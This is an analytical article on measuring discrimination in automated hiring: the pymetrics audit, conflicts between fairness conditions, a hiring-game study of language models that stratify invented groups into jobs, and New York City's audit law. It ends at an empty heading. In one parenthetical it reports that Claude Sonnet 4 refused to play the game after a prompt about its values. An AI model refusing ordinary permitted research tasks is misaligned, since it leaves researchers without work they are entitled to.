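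Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a hypothetical model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She says in an interview by Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the researchers found roughly this pattern.

Combining positions into occupations also hid most of the gaps. The average impact ratio was above 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on only eight and ten positions respectively. After correction, 16.7% of positions in computing and mathematics showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales.

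Adverse impact by sex was rare. Bommasani and colleagues found it against women at 17 positions and against men at one. When they combined sex with race, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own subgroup. These shares are higher than the 26% for Black applicants as a whole partly because the comparison is stricter. If everyone reports both sex and race, the highest selection rate among subgroups is at least as high as the highest among racial groups.

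### Repeated rejection

The pymetrics data also show outcomes for the same people across employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the models' decisions about each person were independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different models score the same results. Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections in that experiment were consistent with independent decisions.

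The researchers also ran 939 real applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers restricted the models to positions an applicant might plausibly have sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

None of the group measures in the earlier sections shows whether the same people are rejected everywhere, because two groups could have equal selection rates at every position even if this happened to some members of each group.

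### Limits of the data, and responses

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. More than half of applicants have no recorded country, and only 16% gave the United States. Some of the positions may therefore have been outside US employment law, so applying a US standard to them does not establish that anyone broke US law. The recommendations are only one stage of hiring, and Bommasani and colleagues do not know how recruiters used them. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same employers equally well.

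Co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University (2026) that the cause of the gaps is unknown. Applicants don't give the models their names, sex or race. Smith reports Bana's guess that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and someone near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers cannot test them with these data.

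The vendor, pymetrics, has not publicly defended the results. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*.

A recruiter's blog post, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, accepts the position-level results but objects to treating one game-based product as representative of all hiring software. It also notes that 84% of applicants applied to only one position and 0.02% to ten, so the 4% who were rejected ten times out of ten are only about 20 people. These are fair objections to broad claims about the labour market, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise. The objections do not weaken the evidence that pooling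 hid large gaps at this vendor.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact by position, which New York City's guidance does not appear to require. The recommendation is sound for testing a selection procedure, provided auditors also report how many positions had too few applicants to test.

### Conditions that involve qualifications

Holding the position constant still leaves open whether the applicants for it were equally qualified. Let Y record whether a candidate is truly suitable for the job, and let Z be some other relevant characteristic, such as a licence or a test score. Three common fairness conditions each require a different conditional mutual information to be zero:

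conditional demographic parity: I(G; S | Z) = 0

equalized odds: I(G; S | Y) = 0

calibration: I(G; Y | S) = 0

Conditional demographic parity means that candidates who are alike in Z have the same chance of selection in every group. Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, means that the chance of selection is the same in every group among suitable candidates and, separately, among unsuitable candidates.

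Calibration reverses the roles of S and Y. It requires the same share of candidates with a given decision or score to be suitable in every group. Many researchers use a stricter definition for scores, under which, for example, 70% of candidates with a score of 0.7 must be suitable. Equal shares across groups make the conditional mutual information zero, even if every score is too high.

### Why the conditions conflict

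The groups' base rates are the shares of their candidates who are suitable. When these differ, an employer generally can't satisfy all the conditions at once. Applying the chain rule in two different orders gives

I(G; Y) + I(G; S | Y) = I(G; S) + I(G; Y | S)

If base rates differ, I(G; Y) is positive, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then also be positive, so demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold.

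In this example, 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in A and 20 in B are suitable. The employer selects 80% of A's suitable applicants and 20% of its unsuitable ones. The table shows three ways the employer could treat B, selecting 80% of its suitable applicants in each case.

| | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Selection rate | Suitable share of those selected |
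|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, equalized odds | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32% | 50% |
| Group B, same suitable share | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, same selection rate | 16 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 50% | 32% |

Under equalized odds, the two sides of the identity are 0.073 + 0 and 0.024 + 0.049 bits. The association between group and suitability remains. About a third of it appears as a gap in selection rates, and the rest as group differences in the proportion of selected and of rejected candidates who are suitable.

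To see why equalized odds and calibration conflict, let p be a group's base rate and v the suitable share of those selected. Let t and f be the selection rates for suitable and unsuitable candidates. Then

f / t = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

Equalized odds make f/t the same in both groups, and calibration makes v the same. The base rates must then be equal, unless the employer selects no unsuitable candidates. Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent relation in 2017 in work on software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

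Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Suppose that suitable candidates have the same average score, a, in both groups, and unsuitable candidates have the same average score, b. If the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

This can hold for two different values of p only if a = 1 and b = 0, so that the scores predict suitability perfectly.

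The same arithmetic shows that equalized odds and demographic parity conflict when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is f + p × (t − f), where p is the share of its candidates who are suitable, and t and f are the selection rates for suitable and unsuitable candidates. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in every group, so groups with different values of p can have equal selection rates only if t = f, which means that suitable candidates are no more likely to be selected than unsuitable ones.

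The theorems show that a conflict exists but not that it is large. If 45 of B's applicants were suitable instead of 20, then under equalized odds 77% of those selected from B would be suitable, close to A's 80%. An employer could then nearly satisfy both conditions. When the conflict is large, the employer has to decide whose interests matter most. Equalized odds protect suitable applicants from having worse chances because of their group. An equal suitable share lets the employer interpret a recommendation the same way for either group. Of the three, only demographic parity doesn't require anyone to judge who was suitable.

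### Choosing what to hold constant

Comparing similarly qualified candidates is most justified when a qualification is essential to the job. A hospital cannot hire surgeons without medical licences, so if a gap disappears among licensed applicants, we learn little from it about the hospital's choices. The Supreme Court wanted a comparison with the qualified workforce in *Wards Cove* for the same reason. Without such a comparison, an employer could look biased because of differences that arose before anyone applied.

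Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, made this kind of adjustment for individual graduate programs. In four cases they found no evidence that an applicant's sex mattered. Any advantage they found went to the sex with fewer applicants. The Berkeley figures for department A follow the same pattern, although they are not adjusted for qualifications.

But conditioning on a variable also treats any gap it produces as acceptable. Under the rule that stockroom workers must be six feet tall, men and women of the same height have the same chance of selection, so the conditional mutual information given height is zero. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the conditioning variable Z, however irrelevant Z is to the job. An employer could therefore make any fixed rule pass by conditioning on whatever the rule uses. Including a variable needs to be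 justified by evidence about the job, not by the fact that the variable explains the gap.

Credentials are a harder case because they can be relevant to the job and still reflect earlier discrimination. Suppose that half of each group has the skill to manage a team. Past employers gave management experience to 80% of the skilled people in A but only 40% of those in B, and to nobody without the skill. A new employer hires everyone with management experience, which is 40% of A and 20% of B. For groups of equal size, the same hires give three different results:

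| Held constant | Mutual information between group and selection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.035 bits |
| Management experience | 0 bits |
| Skill | 0.062 bits |

Adjusting for experience removes the gap, while adjusting for skill makes it larger. The new employer can argue that it treated equally experienced people equally, that everyone it hired was skilled, and that it did not cause the earlier discrimination. A skilled applicant from B can reply that the employer relied on a credential it could have replaced with a test of skill. Both arguments carry some weight in US law, because an employer may defend a practice as job related, and a claimant may respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

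Selection processes also rely on credentials from earlier ones. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* mentions that for decades US presidents chose Supreme Court justices only from people who had risen through the federal courts. An analyst who compared nominees only with federal judges would miss any unfairness in who had become a judge. The article reports that newer methods of measuring racism and sexism find a larger, systemic effect.

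Which variables to control for depends on the question. An analyst should control for skills the job demonstrably needs when judging whether an employer treats equally qualified people alike, but leave the credential out when judging how much group affects who gets the job, including through education and earlier employment. Reporting only the version with the most control variables makes the employer's conduct look better or worse for reasons the reader can't check. It is safer to report the unadjusted gap and then show how it changes as each variable is added.

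### Performance is known only for people who were hired

Checking equalized odds requires knowing Y for every applicant, but an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. Suppose an employer hires 32 of 100 applicants from group B, and 16 of them do well. If none of the 68 rejected applicants would have done well, the employer hired all of the suitable people. If all 68 would have done well, it hired only 16 of 84, or 19%. Based on these records, the share of suitable applicants hired could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

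Comparing how the two groups' hires perform can be misleading. In the earlier example, under equalized odds, 80% of A's hires were suitable and 50% of B's were. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the employer had set a lower standard for B, even though equally suitable people had equal chances in both groups.

In the interview by Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. For example, the employer could use a lottery to hire 17 of the 68 people it would otherwise have rejected. If one of the 17 did well, the employer would estimate that four of the 68 were suitable, and that it had originally selected about 16 of the 20 suitable applicants, or 80%. This estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on a single success. The employer would also make some poor hires, but no statistical adjustment of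 the existing records can supply the same information without further assumptions.

Even for people who are hired, the measure of performance may be biased. If managers underrate members of B, a model that reproduces the ratings can satisfy equalized odds with respect to those ratings while rejecting suitable people. The pymetrics models use employees whom the company's researchers describe as successful in their roles as positive examples, and random profiles as negative examples, so they never compare good performers with bad ones. placementist objects that a model trained this way learns who resembles the existing staff, not who can do the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicants' quality or of the models' accuracy, so their data can't show whether this objection is correct.

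### Exempt and non-exempt information

Employers may need to allow for essential qualifications without excusing every disparity that accompanies them. In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020), Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues propose dividing the total disparity into an exempt part, which the essential qualifications account for, and a non-exempt remainder. A developer could then train a model to reduce only the non-exempt part.

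Their method builds on partial information decomposition, which separates the information that two variables carry about a third. Here the two variables are the decision S and the exempt variable Z, and the third is group. Redundant information is available from either S or Z. Unique information is available from S but not from Z. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. Then

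I(G; S) = unique + redundant

I(G; S | Z) = unique + synergistic

In the two-department example, all 0.044 bits are redundant, because the decision gives no information about group beyond what the choice of department gives. If that choice is exempt, no non-exempt information remains. In the management-experience example, treating experience as exempt makes all 0.035 bits redundant. Treating skill as exempt instead makes all 0.035 bits unique, because skill is unrelated to group. There are then also 0.027 bits of synergistic information.

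In the example of doctors and nurses, the entire bit of information is synergistic, because neither the recommendation nor the position alone gives any information about sex, but the two together identify it. Conditional mutual information counts this as a disparity, which seems right if the software chose men as doctors and women as nurses because of their sex.

But the same table could have a different cause. Suppose the software ignored sex and position and recommended everyone who passed a fair test, which half of the men and half of the women did. The counts would be identical if the men who passed had all applied to be doctors and the men who failed had all applied to be nurses, while the reverse was true of the women. This is very unlikely, but it shows that we cannot tell from the counts alone whether sex influenced the decisions.

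Dutta and colleagues listed properties that a measure of non-exempt discrimination should have, and proved that no measure calculated only from observed data can have them all. Their preferred measure therefore uses a causal model, which specifies how a person's group affects their other characteristics and the decision. Because employers rarely have a causal model they can defend, they also examined measures that use only observed data and satisfy some of the properties, and used one of these to train a model. Both kinds of measure require someone to decide which qualifications are exempt.

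## A simulated hiring game with invented groups

In real hiring records, a gap between groups may reflect differences in qualifications that nobody recorded. Experimenters can rule this out by inventing candidates who are all equally likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues did this to test large language models, using a game that psychologists had designed for people. They presented the work in an oral session at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026.

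### The game and its first players

The player is a hiring consultant in an invented town, Toma City, whose residents belong to four groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Forty vacancies come up one at a time, and each draws one candidate from each group. The player picks a candidate, immediately learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The player doesn't know that every candidate has a 90% chance of succeeding in every job.

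The vacancies are for 20 real occupations in four classes, which differ in how competent and how warm Americans consider the people who do them. Doctors rate high on both, lawyers are seen as competent but cold, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors rate low on both. According to the supplement to *Costly Exploration*, the human study, 100 people rated 24 occupations for this purpose. The psychologists dropped four that did not fit clearly into one class.

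A player can expect 36 points whichever candidates they choose, so sorting the groups into different jobs gains them nothing. But players see only how the people they hired performed. If a Tufa does well as a janitor, choosing another Tufa as a cashier can seem safer than trying a Weki. A player who does this in every class may end up with a different group in each. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already argued that false stereotypes can arise this way, without prejudice or faulty reasoning.

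Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, ran the game with 403 online workers. About half made their own choices and earned a cent per point on top of $3. The rest watched the town's mayor choose at random. Those who chose spread the groups much less evenly across jobs, and afterwards they rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence. Simulated players using a standard learning algorithm, with no group loyalties or memory limits, also produced stratified hiring. Entropy differed by 0.645 between these simulated players and random ones, compared with 0.476 between the people who chose and those who watched, so stratifying more than people do is not in itself a sign of worse reasoning.

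Wu and colleagues gave language models almost the same instructions. They ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked the model to reason first (chain-of-thought prompting). They compared the models' choices with those of 200 people from the earlier experiments.

### Three indices

The stratification index measures how far each group's hires are from an even spread over the four job classes:

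stratification index = log₂ 4 − average over groups of H(J | g)

It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 if each group works in only one class. Wu and colleagues calculate it for each run and average the results, so opposite patterns in different runs don't cancel out as they could in a pooled table.

Between-group divergence is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over pairs of groups within a run. It measures whether the groups hold different jobs, not just whether each group is concentrated in particular jobs.

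The third index, which Wu and colleagues call the group assignment stochasticity index, measures variation across runs. It compares a group's job distributions in two runs, again using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and averages over groups and pairs of runs. The index would be low if a model made most Tufas doctors in every run, and high if it made most of them doctors in one run and janitors in the next. When stratification is high, high variation suggests that the pattern arose during the game, while low variation suggests that the model associated certain groups with certain jobs from the start.

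### Scores for people and models

The table gives the scores from the paper's January 2026 version, which was revised in July. The frontier models, the most advanced in the test, are Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

| | Stratification index | Between-group divergence | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.29 | – |
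| People | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Frontier models, mean | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Suppose each group is concentrated in a different class, with the same share of hires in that class for every group and the rest spread evenly over the other three classes. A stratification index of 0.84 then means that 76% of each group's hires are in its main class, 1.39 means 90%, and 1.83 means 98%. So people stratified the groups heavily, and o3 did so almost completely.

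Among the models that do not reason by default, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 1.79, when asked only for an answer. Qwen with chain-of-thought prompting had the lowest score among the frontier models, 0.89, which is close to the human score.

Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors in every family tested. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku scored below 0.23, no higher than random assignment would. The ratio is therefore less informative than the two scores. A model could also score very low by hiring one group for every job, so a very low score doesn't prove that a model treated the groups equally.

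The same newer models did better on BBQ, a benchmark that uses single questions to test whether models rely on social stereotypes. The contrast is plausible because a model that never makes a stereotyped remark can still keep hiring from whichever group succeeded last time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not describe the systems now in use.

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reported the results as evidence that models form new biases. But the three indices measure only who got which job, so a model could get a high stratification index by repeating whatever had worked, without any general belief about the groups. Bai and colleagues also asked their participants what they thought of each group.

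### Equal weights and mutual information

Wu and colleagues prove that the stratification index equals the mutual information between group and job, averaged over runs. The proof requires each class to have the same number of vacancies. It also weights each group's entropy by that group's share of hires, although the definition could be read as a plain average over the four groups.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten jobs of type X and ten of type Y. Group A gets all ten X jobs and eight Y jobs, and group B gets the other two Y jobs. The entropy of A's job distribution is 0.991 bits and that of B's is zero. Weighting by hires gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.991 = 0.11 bits, which is the mutual information. Weighting the groups equally gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.991 = 0.50 bits. The equal-weight figure is higher because B's two hires count as much as A's 18.

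The player chooses a group in every round, so the number of hires per group can vary. For example, a player might hire 37 Tufas, spread almost evenly over the four classes, and one member of each of the other three groups, with those three all in the same class. The mutual information would be 0.16 bits, but the index with equal weights would be 1.50, higher than the frontier models' mean. This player almost excludes three groups from work, which is a serious disparity, but does not sort the groups into different kinds of jobs.

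Between-group divergence helps tell these cases apart. For this player it would be 0.31 bits, because the three small groups have identical job distributions. The frontier models average 0.69 bits, so near-exclusion of this kind is unlikely to explain most of their stratification. Publishing the number of hires per group would show how much the weighting matters.

The index requires equal vacancies in every class, which would be a bigger problem for anyone who applied it to a real employer. If 70% of jobs are in one class and 10% in each of the other three, an employer that places every group in exactly those proportions has a stratification index of 0.64 but mutual information of zero. Mutual information is the better measure there because it compares each group's placements with the jobs available instead of with an even spread.

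### How much of the score is chance

Random assignment scored 0.25 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.29), well above the 0.16 bits that the earlier approximate bias formula gives for mutual information.

An exact calculation for the stratification index comes closer to the random score. If each group gets ten hires and each hire's class is an independent random draw, the average index is 0.25 bits. With exactly ten vacancies in each class, the average is 0.19 bits, or about 0.22 if the number of hires per group varies by chance. Sampling alone therefore accounts for the random score.

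The random score of 0.25 is better used as a threshold, and the scores of humans and frontier models are all far above it. Subtracting it from every score to remove the effect of chance would be a mistake, because a player that follows a rigid rule leaves less room for random variation, and o3's score is already close to the maximum of 2.

### Divergence or distance?

Wu and colleagues define between-group divergence as the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits, but their published numbers better match its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, calculated with natural logarithms.

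If each group concentrates in its own class to the same degree, the stratification index determines the divergence between any two groups. The table compares these implied values with the published ones. For random assignment, the implied values instead come from comparing two groups with ten random hires each. The GPT-4o row is from a version of the game with real racial groups and a prompt that asks only for an answer.

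| | Stratification index | Implied divergence, bits | Implied distance, natural logarithms | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Frontier models, mean | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, real groups | 1.52 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two scales give the same number at 0.69, so scores near the frontier mean can't be used to tell them apart, but scores at the ends of the table can. The published score for random assignment is more than twice the divergence expected from chance, but almost exactly the expected distance. For o3, the published 0.80 is well below the implied divergence and equal to the implied distance.

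A simple explanation is that the researchers may have used the `jensenshannon` function from the Python library SciPy, which returns the distance instead of the divergence. Two of the paper's appendices also refer to the Jensen–Shannon "distance". This is an inference from the published numbers, and it assumes that the groups were about equally concentrated. The project's code would show which quantity the researchers calculated.

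The rankings in the table would not change, but the sizes of the gaps would. o3's score is 1.4 times the human score on the published scale, and twice the human score if the implied divergences are right. A distance calculated with natural logarithms has a maximum of 0.83, not 1, so a score of 0.80 means the groups had almost no jobs in common.

### New patterns and old associations

The scale of the variation index is uncertain in the same way. If the published scores are distances calculated with natural logarithms, a model that put each group in a single class, chosen at random in each run, would score about 0.62. Two runs would put the group in different classes three times out of four, and those pairs would have the maximum distance of 0.83. Gemini scored 0.60 with either prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.61 with chain-of-thought prompting. These scores are strong evidence that the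 same group got different jobs in different runs.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when asked for an answer alone, although its stratification index of 1.79 was among the highest. It must have put the same groups in much the same classes in most runs. Wu and colleagues cite the average of 0.52 across models as evidence that the patterns arise during the game, but the average does not show this exception.

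Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models associated the invented names with particular jobs before receiving any feedback. They gave each model a single vacancy at a time, with 20 trials for each of the 20 jobs, and combined each model's 400 choices into one table. The stratification index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because every value was below the random score of 0.25, they concluded that the models had no such associations.

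But the random score of 0.25 is for 40 hires, and chance has a much smaller effect with 400. If a model had picked the four groups about equally often, chance would give an index of only about 0.02. The highest values were 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.19 for Qwen, both when asked only for an answer. These two combinations of model and prompt also had the lowest variation across runs. A model that rarely picked some groups would have a higher baseline, so the test does not prove that the associations existed, but it doesn't rule them out either. Even a weak association could influence who gets the first job in each class, and a model that repeats its successes could then turn that into nearly complete stratification.

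Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates. They chose four new sets of jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with these groups, such as surgeon, janitor, housekeeper and programmer.

| Model | Prompt | Stratification index | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 1.21 | 0.28 |
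| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer only | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chain of thought | 1.29 | 0.30 |

Stratification was again high, but variation was at most about half that with the invented groups. Even random hiring would give a variation index of about 0.28 on the distance scale, because a group's ten or so hires would differ from run to run by chance. GPT-4o's placements, at 0.14, were therefore more consistent than random ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reproduced existing stereotypes. That seems right for these jobs, but the researchers chose the jobs to match stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the models would stratify racial groups across an ordinary set of vacancies.

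A stable stereotype may be worse for applicants than a pattern that changes from run to run, because the same people would face the same obstacle at every employer. If the patterns varied, someone whom one employer's model steers towards janitorial work could do better at another employer.

### Prompts, randomness and the setting

Wu and colleagues tried many ways of reducing stratification. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the index for most frontier models, but often not significantly. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's choices more random, made no significant difference for Gemini, GPT-4o or Llama. It significantly lowered Qwen's index, but only to 0.91, which is still above the human score.

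The effect also appeared in other tasks that offered no points. When Wu and colleagues asked models to assign refugees to Canadian cities or conscripts to military camps, the mean stratification index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts. When GPT-4o and Gemini made their choices through a tool, as AI agents do, the index was 1.11 and 1.42.

Lowering every candidate's chance of success from 90% to 10% reduced stratification, because a player whose hires usually fail has a reason to try someone else. The result depended heavily on the prompt. Llama scored 1.23 when asked only for an answer but 0.31 with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o, the least stratified model at 10%, fell below the random score when asked only for an answer. When Wu and colleagues gave each job a success rate that GPT-4o estimated to be realistic, from 6% to 87%, the model scored 0.82 and 0.60 with the two prompts.

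Giving the models more information about candidates also lowered the index. In the refugee setting, it fell by an average of 0.43 when the models received each candidate's age, 0.59 when they received education, and 0.70 when they received both. Most models came close to the random score, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Hair colour and tattoo shape had smaller effects, lowering the index by 0.42 when the models received both.

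A lower score here shows only that ethnic group mattered less. A model might have started sorting refugees by age or education instead, and the index would not detect that. To find out, an analyst could calculate the mutual information between placement and each of the other characteristics.

Three of the prompts appealed to fairness: one told the model to be fair, one described it as valuing equality and fairness, and one said that the town valued diversity. They sometimes reduced stratification, but much less reliably than a change to the scoring. (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after receiving the prompt about its values.)

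### Paying for variety

The most effective change was a diversity bonus, which Bai and colleagues had already tried on people. The player receives an extra 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired in that class of jobs. The player earns a bonus of 1 for the first Tufa hired in a class, ½ for the second and ⅓ for the third, whether or not the hire succeeds.

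With this bonus, almost every combination of model and prompt had a lower stratification index than both random assignment and people playing for the same bonus. Gemini's hiring remained stratified. A player can score below random assignment by deliberately rotating the groups, which spreads them more evenly than a lottery would. If each group gets two or three of the ten vacancies in every class, the index can be as low as 0.03.

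The bonus also makes equal treatment the highest-scoring strategy. Over 40 rounds, spreading the groups evenly earns about 26.7 bonus points, while giving each class to a single group earns 11.7. The expected number of successful hires is 36 either way. The experiment therefore shows that most of the models could follow an incentive to diversify, but not that they would explore more without that incentive.

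Bai and colleagues tested two other remedies on people. One lowered the success rate to 10%. The other made two of the four groups unavailable in 90% of rounds, which forced players to try groups they might otherwise have ignored. The first made hiring more even by 0.402 on their entropy measure and the second by 0.319, compared with 0.390 for the bonus. All three remedies also reduced the differences in how players rated the groups. Bai and colleagues warn that real institutions may resist paying for demographic diversity, and that excluding groups at random, even temporarily, raises ethical problems. Their participants were ordinary online workers, who may behave differently from professional recruiters.

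### When the groups really differ

When Wu and colleagues secretly matched each group to one class of jobs, so that some groups really were better at some jobs, the bonus reduced the share of successful hires because it penalised correct placements.

The number of successes a player loses by spreading groups evenly depends on how much each group's chances differ between classes. In another version of the game, each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class and chances of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. A player who always placed groups in their best classes would expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, compared with 33 for one who spread every group evenly.

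The models did not identify these differences. After 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini which group was most likely to succeed in a job from each class. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and the worst group 23.3% of the time. After 80 rounds, the figure for the best group was 26.2%.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, but more exploration would not have helped much. With ten vacancies in each class, a player who tried every group equally would see only two or three results per group in each class. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 90% and an 85% success rate at the 5% significance level, a player would need nearly 700 hires from each group. Detecting the difference between 90% and 75% by the same standard would still take about 100 from each. The models' answers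 show that they could not identify the best group from the evidence they had, which would have been difficult even for a careful statistician.

An employer considering such a bonus would face the same difficulty. The bonus reduces successful hires when the groups differ in ability but not when they are equally able, and a few dozen hires are rarely enough to tell which is the case.

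## What audits of hiring tools measure

The hiring game shows how a model chooses among equally able candidates. Employers and their auditors have to work with real applicants and whatever records exist. The best-known law specifying what they should calculate uses the impact ratio.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers in the city may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

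The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio from the selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The federal guidelines do not require ratios for the combinations.

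If a tool sorts candidates into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each type. Software that labelled the applicants in the original A and B example as engineers or support staff would have an impact ratio of 0.25 for each label. But if the software only recommended people and a recruiter chose their jobs, the published ratio would be 1.

The scoring rate can also hide a large gap in selection rates, because it counts everyone who scores above the median, and an employer with many applicants will interview far fewer than half of them. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups and 50 in each group score above the median, but 15 of the 20 highest scorers come from one group. The published ratio of scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only those 20, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and their ratio is 0.33.

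One of the two invented audits in the city's rule shows how much small numbers matter. The tool assessed 2,571 people, and the only ratio below 0.8 was 0.79, for Native American women. Seven of the 17 were selected, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but they must explain why and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

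In the other example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and four of the seven racial and ethnic categories have impact ratios below 0.8. The lowest is 0.58, for white applicants. A chi-squared test on all seven categories gives 6.95 with six degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about a third of the time. The rule doesn't require such a test or a confidence interval.

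An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it has never used the tool or if it contributed its own data, even if its applicants are a tiny part of the pool. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, but must explain how the test data was made.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, although someone might use the figure to support a lawsuit under another law.

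### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Other employers might have hidden a bad result or published an audit where the students didn't find it.

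For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone. In an earlier count they cite, 96% of published ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because, if 4% of ratios are low, an audit with 23 ratios will have about one low ratio on average. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small categories.

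The audits had more basic faults too. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. For 62%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for, so nobody could check whether pooling had hidden a gap. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores contained no information about the tool.

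Missing data were the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To estimate the possible effect, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all applicants of unknown sex or race to one group at a time and recalculated that group's ratio. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. The first assumption is extreme, but even 28% leaves a lot of doubt about audits that auditors or vendors described as passes.

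Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

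### Which rules name a measure

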